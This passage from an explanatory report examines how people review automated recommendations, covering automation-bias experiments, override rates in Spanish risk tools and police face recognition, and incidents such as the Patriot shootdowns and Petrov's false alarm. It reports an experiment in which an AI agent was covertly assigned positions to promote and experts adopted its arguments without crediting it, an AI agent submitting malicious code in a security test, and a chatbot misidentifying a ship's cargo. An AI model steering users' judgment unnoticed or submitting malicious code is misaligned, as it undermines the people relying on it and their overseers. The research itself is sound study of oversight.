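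People with favourable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong suggestions, and sceptics were more accurate. Beck and colleagues conclude that it matters who does the reviewing. But the mix of cases favoured sceptics. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so rejecting everything would have been right 57% of the time and accepting everything 43%. The sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions. With software that is right 95% of the time, the same attitude could easily make a reviewer less accurate, so an agency should not pick sceptics to check a reliable system because of this result.

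### Choices with no wrong answer

Experts who work with AI agents (software that carries out a task over many steps) often leave the coding and calculation to the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the expert still makes the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this assumption in an experiment. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report the experiment in full in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*

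Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of what causes what, analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative with the agent Claude Code. They had to recommend whether the cooperative should extend a farm advice programme to all its members or end it. On the way they made four choices of method, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
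- whether to compare farms' levels of productivity, with adjustments, or their changes over time
- whether to assess the programme for all member farms or only for those enrolled
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to larger producers.

In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each of the four choices and for the final recommendation. A competent analyst could defend either option in each case. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. The agent's hidden instructions were to argue for its side honestly, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

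The analysts agreed with the agent on 86% of the choices of method. If they had ignored it, they would have agreed with it 50% of the time by chance. This means that reversing the agent's preference changed the probability that an analyst would choose a given option by 72 percentage points.

This does not mean that the experts made mistakes 86% of the time, or at all. In 77% of the choices the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had none. Accepting a good argument for one of two reasonable options is not a failure of judgment. The participants also knew the statistics but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis.

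Deference is easier to see in the cases where an analyst had already taken a side. When the agent then argued for the other option, analysts changed sides 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them. A coin flip had picked the agent's side, so on average its arguments could not have been better than those for the option the analysts gave up, though some analysts may have heard a better argument than their own.

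The researchers also deliberately strengthened the agent's influence. An ordinary agent might present both options, but this one was instructed to promote one and seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. Ordinary agents do have preferences, though. When the researchers gave the agent no side to take, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The experiment did not measure how strongly it would have pressed them on an analyst. If it pressed them even moderately, analysts in different organisations who used the same agent would tend to make the same choices, and their agreement would be weaker confirmation than it appeared.

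The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller. Its assigned preference moved the recommendation by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), though an experiment with only 50 people could easily have missed a moderate effect. The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the four choices of method. Its assigned preferences on those choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An indirect effect is plausible because the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, and a different measure of yield could move the estimate across that line. An analyst could therefore reject the agent's recommendation and still reach a result that its earlier advice had largely settled. But Herdagdelen and colleagues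 describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs to be confirmed in another experiment.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. People asked why they chose a measure naturally give a reason, and few would add who suggested it, so the low share of mentions is less worrying than it looks. But it means an inspector cannot treat a well-argued written justification as evidence that the expert judged independently.

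The agent also prevented many mistakes. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. An organisation that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would lose this benefit.

A smaller study, Iqbal's *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), found less reassuring results on a task that people could get wrong. Twenty professionals used the same agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts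 may have delegated more and made more mistakes because they were less skilled.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The main figures from these experiments range from 3.9% to 86%. Averaging them would not be meaningful because the experiments differ in what the person could check, how often the advice was right and the consequences of a mistake.

| Experiment | Could the person check the advice? | How often was it right? | What did a mistake cost? |
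|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues, aircraft | Yes, in the easier pictures | Half the time | Nothing |
| Beck and colleagues, emissions tables | Yes, but some checks needed technical understanding | In three of the seven cases counted | For half the participants, a chance at a small bonus |
| Herdagdelen and colleagues, data analysis | No, both options were defensible | No option was right or wrong | Nothing for any real organisation |

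The figures also count different things. One experiment can produce several rates from the same decisions, so people can quote whichever suits their case. The young adults in the aircraft study followed wrong advice in 9% of all the trials counted, and in about 18% of those where the advice was wrong. If their first answers were right as often as in practice, they gave up roughly 35% of the right answers that the AI contradicted. The corresponding figures for the cadets are about 4%, 8% and 10%.

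The data-analysis figure uses yet another scale, on which someone who ignored the machine would score 50%. Horowitz and Kahn's result can be converted to that scale. Half of their participants' first answers already agreed with the random advice, and switching raised the total to about 73%, assuming that nobody switched away from advice they agreed with. The gap between "23% switched" and "86% followed the agent" is therefore much smaller than it sounds. The results still differ because following the agent often produced a wrong answer in the aircraft task but never did in the data analysis.

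A machine's accuracy affects how people review its advice, as well as how many errors they face. A reviewer who finds a mistake once a year may have less reason to keep looking than one who finds a mistake in every second case. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The advice in the aircraft and emissions experiments was wrong about half the time, so the results may well understate how often people would follow wrong advice from a system that is nearly always right.

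The choice of participants may have the opposite effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments that looked for automation bias and found much weaker evidence of it when experts did the kind of task they do at work. Many of the experiments with stronger evidence used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. This pattern comes from about a dozen studies that also differed in other ways, such as task difficulty. The causal-inference specialists were doing roughly their usual work and still followed the agent most of the time, but they had no errors to catch.

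An air-defence operator is trained, uses a system that is usually right, and has a few seconds to check it with lives at stake. None of these experiments combined those conditions. The cadets come closest, but they had little training in the task, their adviser was no more accurate than chance, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them.

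## How often operators overrule systems in service

Unlike the experiments, agency records cover trained staff who use real systems and face real consequences. But an agency usually knows only how often its staff departed from the system's advice, and not, as an experimenter does, which advice was wrong.

Two prison departments could both report an override rate of 3%. In one, the software is right 97% of the time, and staff reject exactly the ratings that are wrong. In the other, the software is right 70% of the time, and staff change 3% of ratings at random without opening the file, which catches 3% of the mistakes. Distinguishing the two departments requires cases in which the software was known to be wrong, as it did with the two banks that nearly always followed a credit score. A high override rate needs the same check, because an officer could reach one by tossing a coin.

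### Prison ratings in Catalonia

Catalan prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to rate the risk that inmates will reoffend, harm themselves, attack someone in prison or break the terms of their leave. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, psychologists, social workers and other staff interview each inmate every six months and enter their findings, and a formula calculates a risk level. About a hundred "validators" then decide whether that level fits their colleagues' findings.

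*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an investigation that found staff disagree with the algorithm only 3.2% of the time. A Catalan official told AlgorithmWatch that staff and the algorithm agree in at least 95% of cases. The paper adds that only about 18% of the people the algorithm classed as high-risk went on to reoffend. Staff therefore seem to approve almost all of the algorithm's classifications, even though about four in five of its high-risk ones turn out to be wrong.

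The table covers 1,000 imaginary inmates and uses accuracy figures that AlgorithmWatch takes from an official 2014 report. The tool gave a medium or high rating to 77% of the people who reoffended, and a low rating to 57% of those who did not.

| | Rated medium or high | Rated low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 84 | 25 | 109 |
| Did not reoffend | 383 | 508 | 891 |
| Total | 467 | 533 | 1,000 |

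The 18% is 84 out of 467, so it seems to cover medium and high ratings together. These people reoffended nearly four times as often as those with a low rating, of whom about 5% did. A high rating means someone is more likely than most to reoffend, which can be true even if they never do. A validator who knew only these averages would have no reason to change anyone's rating. The 3.2% covers every rating, including the low ones that the 18% leaves out.

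The department also cannot judge an override only by what the inmate did next. An override rate of 3.2% gives 32 overrides in the table. If staff lowered 32 of the medium and high ratings at random, about 26 of those changes would look justified because the person did not reoffend. If they lowered all 467, 82% of the changes would look justified, even though staff would have cleared all 84 people the tool had correctly flagged. A fairer test would compare the people whose ratings staff lowered with similar people whose ratings they left alone. If staff have useful knowledge of their own, the first group should reoffend less.

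Some of the agreement comes from the procedure itself. The formula uses what staff learned in their own interviews, so they have influenced the rating before anyone validates it. The rating is also separate from the decision about leave or parole. The same official told AlgorithmWatch that a high rating does not prevent an inmate from going out and a low one does not mean release, so a prison board could accept every rating and still depart from what the ratings suggest. However, *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), a study by lawyers and statisticians, reports that prosecutors tend to give medium and high ratings great weight without allowing for their limits.

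A better reason for suspicion is that the tool is not very accurate. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the tool, gives its full version a score of 0.68 for violent reoffending, which means that it rates a person who reoffended violently above one who did not about 68% of the time. Chance would give 50%. Someone with comparable evidence of her own should disagree with such a tool fairly often. So the validators either have little evidence beyond what the formula already uses, or have it and seldom act on it. The screen may discourage them from acting on it. As Agudo and colleagues describe it, the screen has one button to confirm the rating and another to modify it, so validators never record a judgment of their own, and it does not show them how often high ratings turn out to be wrong.

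The audit also suggests that the most valuable overrides would often be those that raise a rating. Counting only high ratings as warnings, the auditors found that the full version missed 72% of the people who later reoffended violently. The administration's cut-offs keep false alarms low but lead to many misses. (The audit's figure of 18.72% is the share of all reoffenders whom the full version rated high, and is unrelated to the 18% above.) The auditors recommended that the department systematically record who reoffends, and it would need the same records to find out whether its staff's overrides are any good.

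### Spain's domestic violence ratings

Police in most of Spain use VioGén to estimate how likely a woman who has suffered violence from a partner or former partner is to suffer it again. An officer fills in a form, the software assigns a risk level, and each level brings compulsory protection measures. Police have made more than 7.1 million assessments since 2007, according to the interior ministry's current protocol, *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025). Officers accept about 95% of the ratings, according to officials in a New York Times report that The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) cites a 2022 audit in which officers had likewise changed about 5% of the ratings.

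Officers may raise a rating but may not lower it, so the 5% leaves out every case in which an officer thought the software's rating was too high. It may also leave out some upward changes. The current protocol lets officers complete the first form as many times as they need, within 72 hours, before sending their report to the court. Two police officers told Martínez Garay's team that almost every item on the form requires judgment, such as whether a man is excessively jealous. An officer who finds a "low" rating implausible could reconsider those answers, and if the new answers produced "medium", the records would show that the officer agreed with the software.

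Whether a 5% change rate is enough depends on which ratings officers change. Martínez Garay describes a study of 7,147 complaints in which about 14% of the women reported new violence within ten months. In 1,000 such cases, the software would give about 330 women one of the two lowest ratings, and about 30 of those 330 would report new violence. Officers who changed 5% of all ratings would make 50 changes, enough to raise the ratings of all 30 women if they could identify them. If they raised 50 of the low ratings at random, they would reach only four or five of the 30.

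It is even harder to know when VioGén has rated someone's risk too high. In the same study, only 17% of the women rated medium or above reported a new attack. But the police had protected these women, and some of the apparent false alarms may be attacks that the protection prevented. Among 194 women who had been given some level of risk but no police protection, 38.7% suffered new violence, compared with 13.6% of those with protection. Protection probably helps, but the size of the gap is doubtful because the 194 cases had come back to police attention through a new complaint and so were likely to include more violence than usual.

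The Star reports a judicial review of 98 homicides in which 55 of the women killed had been rated at negligible or low risk. The ratings may still have some value, because the women who were killed seem to have had higher ratings than most. In an earlier sample of 407 cases that Martínez Garay cites, about 90% of the women had one of those two ratings, though the versions of the tool may differ. Officers could have raised any of the 55 ratings. To find out whether officers use that power well, the ministry would have to compare how often they raised the ratings of women who were later attacked with how often they raised those of similar women who weren't.

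The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the ministry overhauled the system in January 2025 after questions about its effectiveness. The new protocol took effect on 30 June that year. It abolishes the lowest level, "not appreciated", partly because some women with that rating had gone on to suffer serious attacks. Officers can still only raise a rating, and they are instructed to base the change on signs that the form's indicators do not capture. The 95% and 5% figures both predate the revision. The rate at which officers raise ratings may now fall even if they are just as careful, because they no longer have to move women out of the abolished level.

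Martínez Cristóbal argues that fear of blame keeps the override rate low. An official who contradicts the software must write a justification and is personally responsible if things go wrong, while one who follows it can point to the protocol. This is plausible, but one of his examples is an officer blamed for lowering a violent man's risk level, which VioGén does not allow. An officer who raises a rating mostly risks wasting police time. If his argument applies to VioGén, officers are probably deterred by the extra paperwork and by knowing that they will face little criticism for leaving a "low" rating unchanged.

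### Airline passengers and faces in the crowd

People who review airline passengers' booking data reject most of the flags the software sends them. The EU's figures count passengers as wrongly flagged if reviewers rejected them, and at least five in six of those flagged in 2018 and 2019 fell into this group. An override rate of at least 83% rules out wholesale rubber-stamping.

The override rate does not show that the reviewers were right, because their decisions also determine the software's error rate. The same was true of the British Transport Police's false alerts. If a reviewer wrongly discarded a match, it would count as the software's mistake.

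Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, of the University of Essex, observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition in London in 2018 and 2019. They were able to analyse 42 alerts, of which officers judged 26 credible and 16 not. Four of the 26 people disappeared into the crowd before anyone could stop them. Officers stopped the other 22, and identity checks showed that the system had matched eight of them correctly and 14 incorrectly.

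The officers therefore rejected 38% of the alerts, far more than the Catalan or Spanish staff, but stopped more wrong people than right ones. Even if all 16 rejections were correct, they caught only 16 of at least 30 false alerts, just over half. The real share could be lower, because nobody checked the identities of the people they let pass. Fussey and Murray described a presumption in favour of intervening, in which officers tended to treat an alert as grounds for a stop unless something counted against it. The counts are consistent with that description, but also with officers studying the pictures carefully and finding them difficult to tell apart.

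The force's current system produces far fewer false alerts. If a typical deployment in 2026 produced eight or nine alerts, as those at London Bridge and Harlesden did, the thirteen confirmed false alerts were less than 1% of the total. An officer who caught every false alert and accepted every true one would now have an override rate below 1%. The change in software could account for a fall to that level from the 38% of the early trials, so the fall would not by itself show that officers had stopped thinking.

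### A fault that produced wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced a set of cases in which the recommendation was known to be wrong. The other records contain no such set. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the screeners who answer the county's child-welfare hotline and decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, screeners also saw a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from public records about the family. When the score for the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the county expected an investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

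The fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so the model treated parts of a family's history as absent. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and found that most matched or were close to what the screeners had seen, but some were far off. Their full analysis covers 11,802 reports, including those from before the tool was introduced.

When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, screeners generally investigated about 30% of cases, but they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one shown. They also noticed some scores that were too high. They closed 34% of all cases flagged for mandatory investigation and 43% of those flagged by mistake, even though each closure required a supervisor's approval.

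Later visits to the families suggest that the screeners had good reason to depart from the low scores. Among the investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the visiting social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the rest.

The screeners could do this because they had information besides the score. They heard the call, which the model did not use, and they could open the county's records, which still showed the history that the model had read as zero. They also had time to look, and they had learned to assess families before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing only the score may have helped, because a neat summary of the inputs might have persuaded screeners not to open the records. They acknowledge that such a summary could also have exposed the fault. Their study is retrospective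 and cannot separate these explanations. It also does not show whether screeners who had only ever worked with the tool would have done as well.

The screeners need not have realised that anything was wrong with the software. Someone who reads the file and weighs it alongside the score will tend to depart from a score that leaves out half the file. This is encouraging for the last-word principle, since a person can correct a machine without diagnosing its fault. But a missing history is easy to correct in this way. If the model had used complete records but given one item the wrong weight, the file would have helped the screeners much less.

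The screeners' record is almost too good in one respect. Among the cases that should have had a mandatory flag, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Yet the share of such cases that they investigated had risen from 58% to 71% when the county introduced the tool. If the tool caused that rise, it is odd that the displayed score made so little difference. The recalculation may be partly responsible, because it used later records, and some details, such as who was suspected of harming the child, can change as a case develops. If an investigation added facts that raised a family's recalculated score, screeners would appear to have spotted risks that nobody had recorded at the time of the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores much less than the fault did. Even so, how much the screeners compensated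 for the fault is less certain than whether they did.

The screeners also went ahead with investigations in 57% of the cases that the screen had flagged by mistake. Many of these may have deserved an investigation anyway, since a child can be at risk even when the score is wrong, and the county investigated about 45% of all the cases in the study.

### Alerts in cyber defence

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack, deal with false alarms all day. Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). The title reflects how analysts perceive their work and is not a measured error rate. Analysts attributed many supposed false positives to legitimate activity that the software had correctly detected. For instance, the software may flag an unusual command that the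 analyst knows a colleague in the IT department runs every Friday.

The analyst dismisses these alarms using local knowledge that the software lacks, just as the child-welfare screeners relied on the call. The dismissals therefore do not mean that the analyst reads computer logs better than the software. An attacker could exploit this knowledge by imitating the Friday command, because the analyst would already have an explanation for the alarm. Nobody would discover the attack without a later check on dismissed alarms.

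Analysts who use newer AI assistants may still make the decisions themselves. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) followed 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to a language model over ten months. They mostly asked it to explain technical data, such as an unfamiliar command, or to improve their writing, and seldom used it for high-stakes verdicts. An override rate would be of little use to a manager here, because the assistant rarely makes a recommendation that an analyst could reject. The assistant could still mislead an analyst by explaining a malicious command as routine, and she would then close the alarm believing the judgment was her own. The data-analysis experiment found this kind of influence among specialists, who adopted an agent's arguments but seldom mentioned the agent.

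### Why the rates differ

The published rates run from 3.2% to more than 83%, but they do not count the same thing.

| System | Override rate | Share of what? | If the reviewer does not object |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 3.2% | All ratings | The rating stands |
| VioGén | About 5%, upward only | All ratings | The rating stands and its protection measures apply |
| Child-welfare hotline | 34% | Cases flagged for mandatory investigation | The county investigates |
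| London face-recognition trials | 38% | Alerts that researchers could analyse | Officers try to stop the person |
| EU passenger data | At least 83% | People flagged | The authorities may act on the match |

The two low override rates come from tools that assess everybody, including the many people about whom there is little to dispute, while the three higher rates cover only cases the software had flagged. If Catalonia published an override rate for high ratings alone, it might be well above 3.2%. Override rates also depend on how often the software is wrong. To keep their rate at 5%, passenger-data reviewers would have had to refer a great many people whom they now reject as false matches.

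Access to evidence the system lacks best explains whether people's overrides are good. The hotline screeners had the call and the full records, and security analysts know their own organisation. RisCanvi's validators work largely with findings that the formula has already used. VioGén's protocol asks officers to look for signs beyond the form, but much of what they know about a case is already in it. The London officers were in the weakest position. Until they stopped someone, they had only the same two pictures as the software, and they caught at best about half of its mistakes. Their override rate was high mainly because the software produced so many false alerts.

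Operators with more time do not always override more often. RisCanvi's staff assess an inmate every six months, while London officers had to decide before the person walked out of sight, yet the officers overrode the system far more often. Extra time helps only if operators can use it to find new information. The hotline screeners could read records that contradicted the score, but a validator who spends another hour on the answers that produced the rating will usually arrive at the same rating.

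The default, which takes effect if the reviewer doesn't object, seems to influence reviewers' decisions without determining them. The county's mandatory flag pushed screeners towards investigating, but they still closed a third of the flagged cases. In London the formal rule required an officer's decision before any stop, but in practice officers leaned towards stopping people. A written rule about who decides can therefore be a poor guide to which decision people are under pressure to make.

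Responsibility for a rejected recommendation is the hardest of these influences to isolate, because no agency here varied it while holding the others constant. Allegheny County required a second signature to close a flagged case, which makes overriding more work but also means the screener is not solely responsible for the decision. In Spain, an officer who departs from VioGén's assessment has to write a report explaining why, according to Martínez Cristóbal. The county's rule may be easier on staff, but only a trial of both procedures on the same kind of case could show whether it leads to better overrides.

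## Accidents, wrongful arrests and near misses

Accident investigators start with a decision they already know was wrong. They can often find out what the machine reported, what else the operator could have seen, how much time the operator had and what the operator did. This lets them show how a check failed, but not how often checks fail. Nobody opens an inquiry when a crew correctly ignores a false alarm, and a person wrongly accused without an alibi may never clear their name. Famous successes are no more representative, because people retell the story of an officer who doubted the machine only if the officer was right.

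### Two allied aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait

The Patriot, a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Patriot's manufacturer has described the system as automated with "man-in-the-loop (human) override". During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

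The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should do automatically. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did.

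The crew had very little information that might have changed their minds. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked wider information about nearby aircraft. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained, that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before.

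The missing reply was also weaker confirmation than it seemed, because the Patriot's computer already treats the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, along with the flight path. An operator who took the missing reply as a further reason to fire was therefore counting the same evidence twice.

The inquiry found that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to identify false alarms. Waiting could also have killed them if the missile had been real. The more serious mistake was in the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and also fitted a jet descending to land. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known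 threat from Iraq.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18.

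Commanders had meant the standby rule to give a person the last word, but in practice it let the director fire without intending to. The director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, the general in charge of air defence asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, he was also worried about the crews' "unwarranted trust in automation". That phrase describes the Army better than it describes the crew that shot down the Tornado, because the computer was probably right given what the crew could see in that minute. The Army had much more time, and reports of close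 calls from the 1991 Gulf War, but it still taught crews to trust the system without question.

Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among the Patriot's 11 ballistic-missile engagements in the war, although the computer had classified the Tornado as a different kind of missile. Two in 11 is alarming, but it excludes every false track on which a crew held fire, so it does not measure how often crews failed to catch the machine's mistakes.

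The Army has long required "positive human control" over such weapons, a phrase that Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, officials were satisfied with a "warm body" at the console. After 2003 the Army added false tracks like these to its training and taught operators how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

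### Line-ups that follow a face match

A detective who receives a face match usually has weeks or months to check it. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home for stealing watches from a shop more than a year earlier. Software had matched a poor-quality surveillance image to an old driving-licence photograph of him. A detective then put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who picked Williams. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

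The contractor had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the surveillance video, so she had no evidence separate from the software's. If nobody told her which of the six men the software had picked, she may have made her choice without being influenced by its answer. But the software had searched for someone who looked like the man in the video, and she was then asked to do much the same thing with a smaller set of pictures.

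A line-up can lose much of its value in this way even with a real eyewitness. To use invented rates, suppose a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the line-up. The witness picks an innocent suspect 10% of the time if that suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other five people do. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. But if the suspect is a look-alike whom software found among millions of photographs, the witness might pick him 40% of the time even if he were innocent. Being picked would then multiply the odds by only 1.5. If the odds were even beforehand, the chance of guilt would rise to 86% in the first case and 60% in the second. A detective who treats the two line-ups as equally strong evidence will overestimate the second.

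In New York in 2025, a woman reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her, and police ran a surveillance picture through face-recognition software. They put one of the matches, Trevis Williams, in a photo line-up, and she identified him. She had seen the culprit in person, so she had evidence separate from the software's match. But The New York Times reported that Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. Her description, already in the police file, was the best evidence against the match, but she could not compare height and weight in a line-up of faces.

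Detroit settled with Robert Williams in June 2024. The settlement bars the city's police from arresting anyone based only on a face match or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They need independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime.

Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent more than five months in jail after a software match linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) recounts that officers arrested her in July 2025 while she was babysitting. She had never been to North Dakota and had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. A judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve. The software had searched billions of photographs taken from the internet, and its manufacturer said that trained police officers must corroborate any result independently.

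It is unclear how much anyone did to corroborate this match. West Fargo police admitted "a few errors", including reliance on a partner agency's AI tools. Unlike the Patriot crew, the investigators had plenty of time to look for evidence unrelated to her face. Vagle argues that an ordinary investigation would readily have turned up her alibi. Such an investigation matters more as the set of photographs grows, because a search of billions of faces is likely to find somebody who closely resembles the culprit even if the culprit isn't among them.

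### The airliner that the crew took for a fighter

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use it as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

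The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder code. It did not label the aircraft an airliner, because its radar measured position, height and speed but could not identify aircraft types. But crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. One also reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, probably because his equipment was still querying the area around the airport, where it picked up another aircraft.

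The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. His ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and the airliner had not answered repeated radio warnings. Somebody in the control room called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. A crew member had looked for the flight in a timetable but missed it, and it had also left late.

Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the data from Aegis alone. So the machine had the better information, as Kahn and colleagues say. But the crew seem to have believed that Aegis was showing them a descending fighter, and there is little sign that they distrusted it, so this does not look like algorithm aversion. The screens displayed altitude as a number, and an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing. Teaching the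 crew to trust the computer would not have helped much if they misread its display.

### A false warning of nuclear attack

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov had a few minutes to respond. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors, but in Petrov's own account he telephoned them and reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

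Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision, though he said he had not been certain. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made no sense to him. He knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. The staff who watched the satellite's pictures could not see a missile. Ground radar also showed nothing, though it could not confirm or rule out an attack until some minutes later.

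Petrov's strongest reason for doubting the alarm was that he knew something about how a nuclear war would probably start, which the software did not take into account. This evidence was separate from the satellite data, though he had no better view of the American missile fields than the satellites did. The same reasoning would have misled him if the Americans had really launched five missiles.

How much depended on Petrov is uncertain. The story rests largely on interviews he gave years later. Russian officials have said that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch decision required confirmation from several sources. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, argues in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983? It's complicated* (2022) that a satellite warning alone would not have led to a launch. If so, Petrov's judgment mattered, but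 it was one check among several.

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, the human maintainer of a real software project refused malicious code that an AI agent had submitted.

### The cargo of a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Schuler's (2026) summary, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI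 again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the episode "almost started a war".

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. A commander might have asked where a chatbot's answer came from, but the standard format made it look like ordinary intelligence work. Anyone who approved the boarding based on the report was reviewing an automated recommendation, perhaps without knowing it. The officials who stopped the operation were able to do so because they went back to the evidence behind the report. Reading the report itself more carefully would have done little good.

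Much about the AI's role remains unknown. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while Schuler attributes it to the chatbot. Keating notes that it is unclear exactly how the analyst used AI and how the error came to light, yet calls the incident an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias. That goes too far without knowing what the manifest said, because if it was ambiguous, a reasonable analyst might have reached the same conclusion without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

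### The school in Minab

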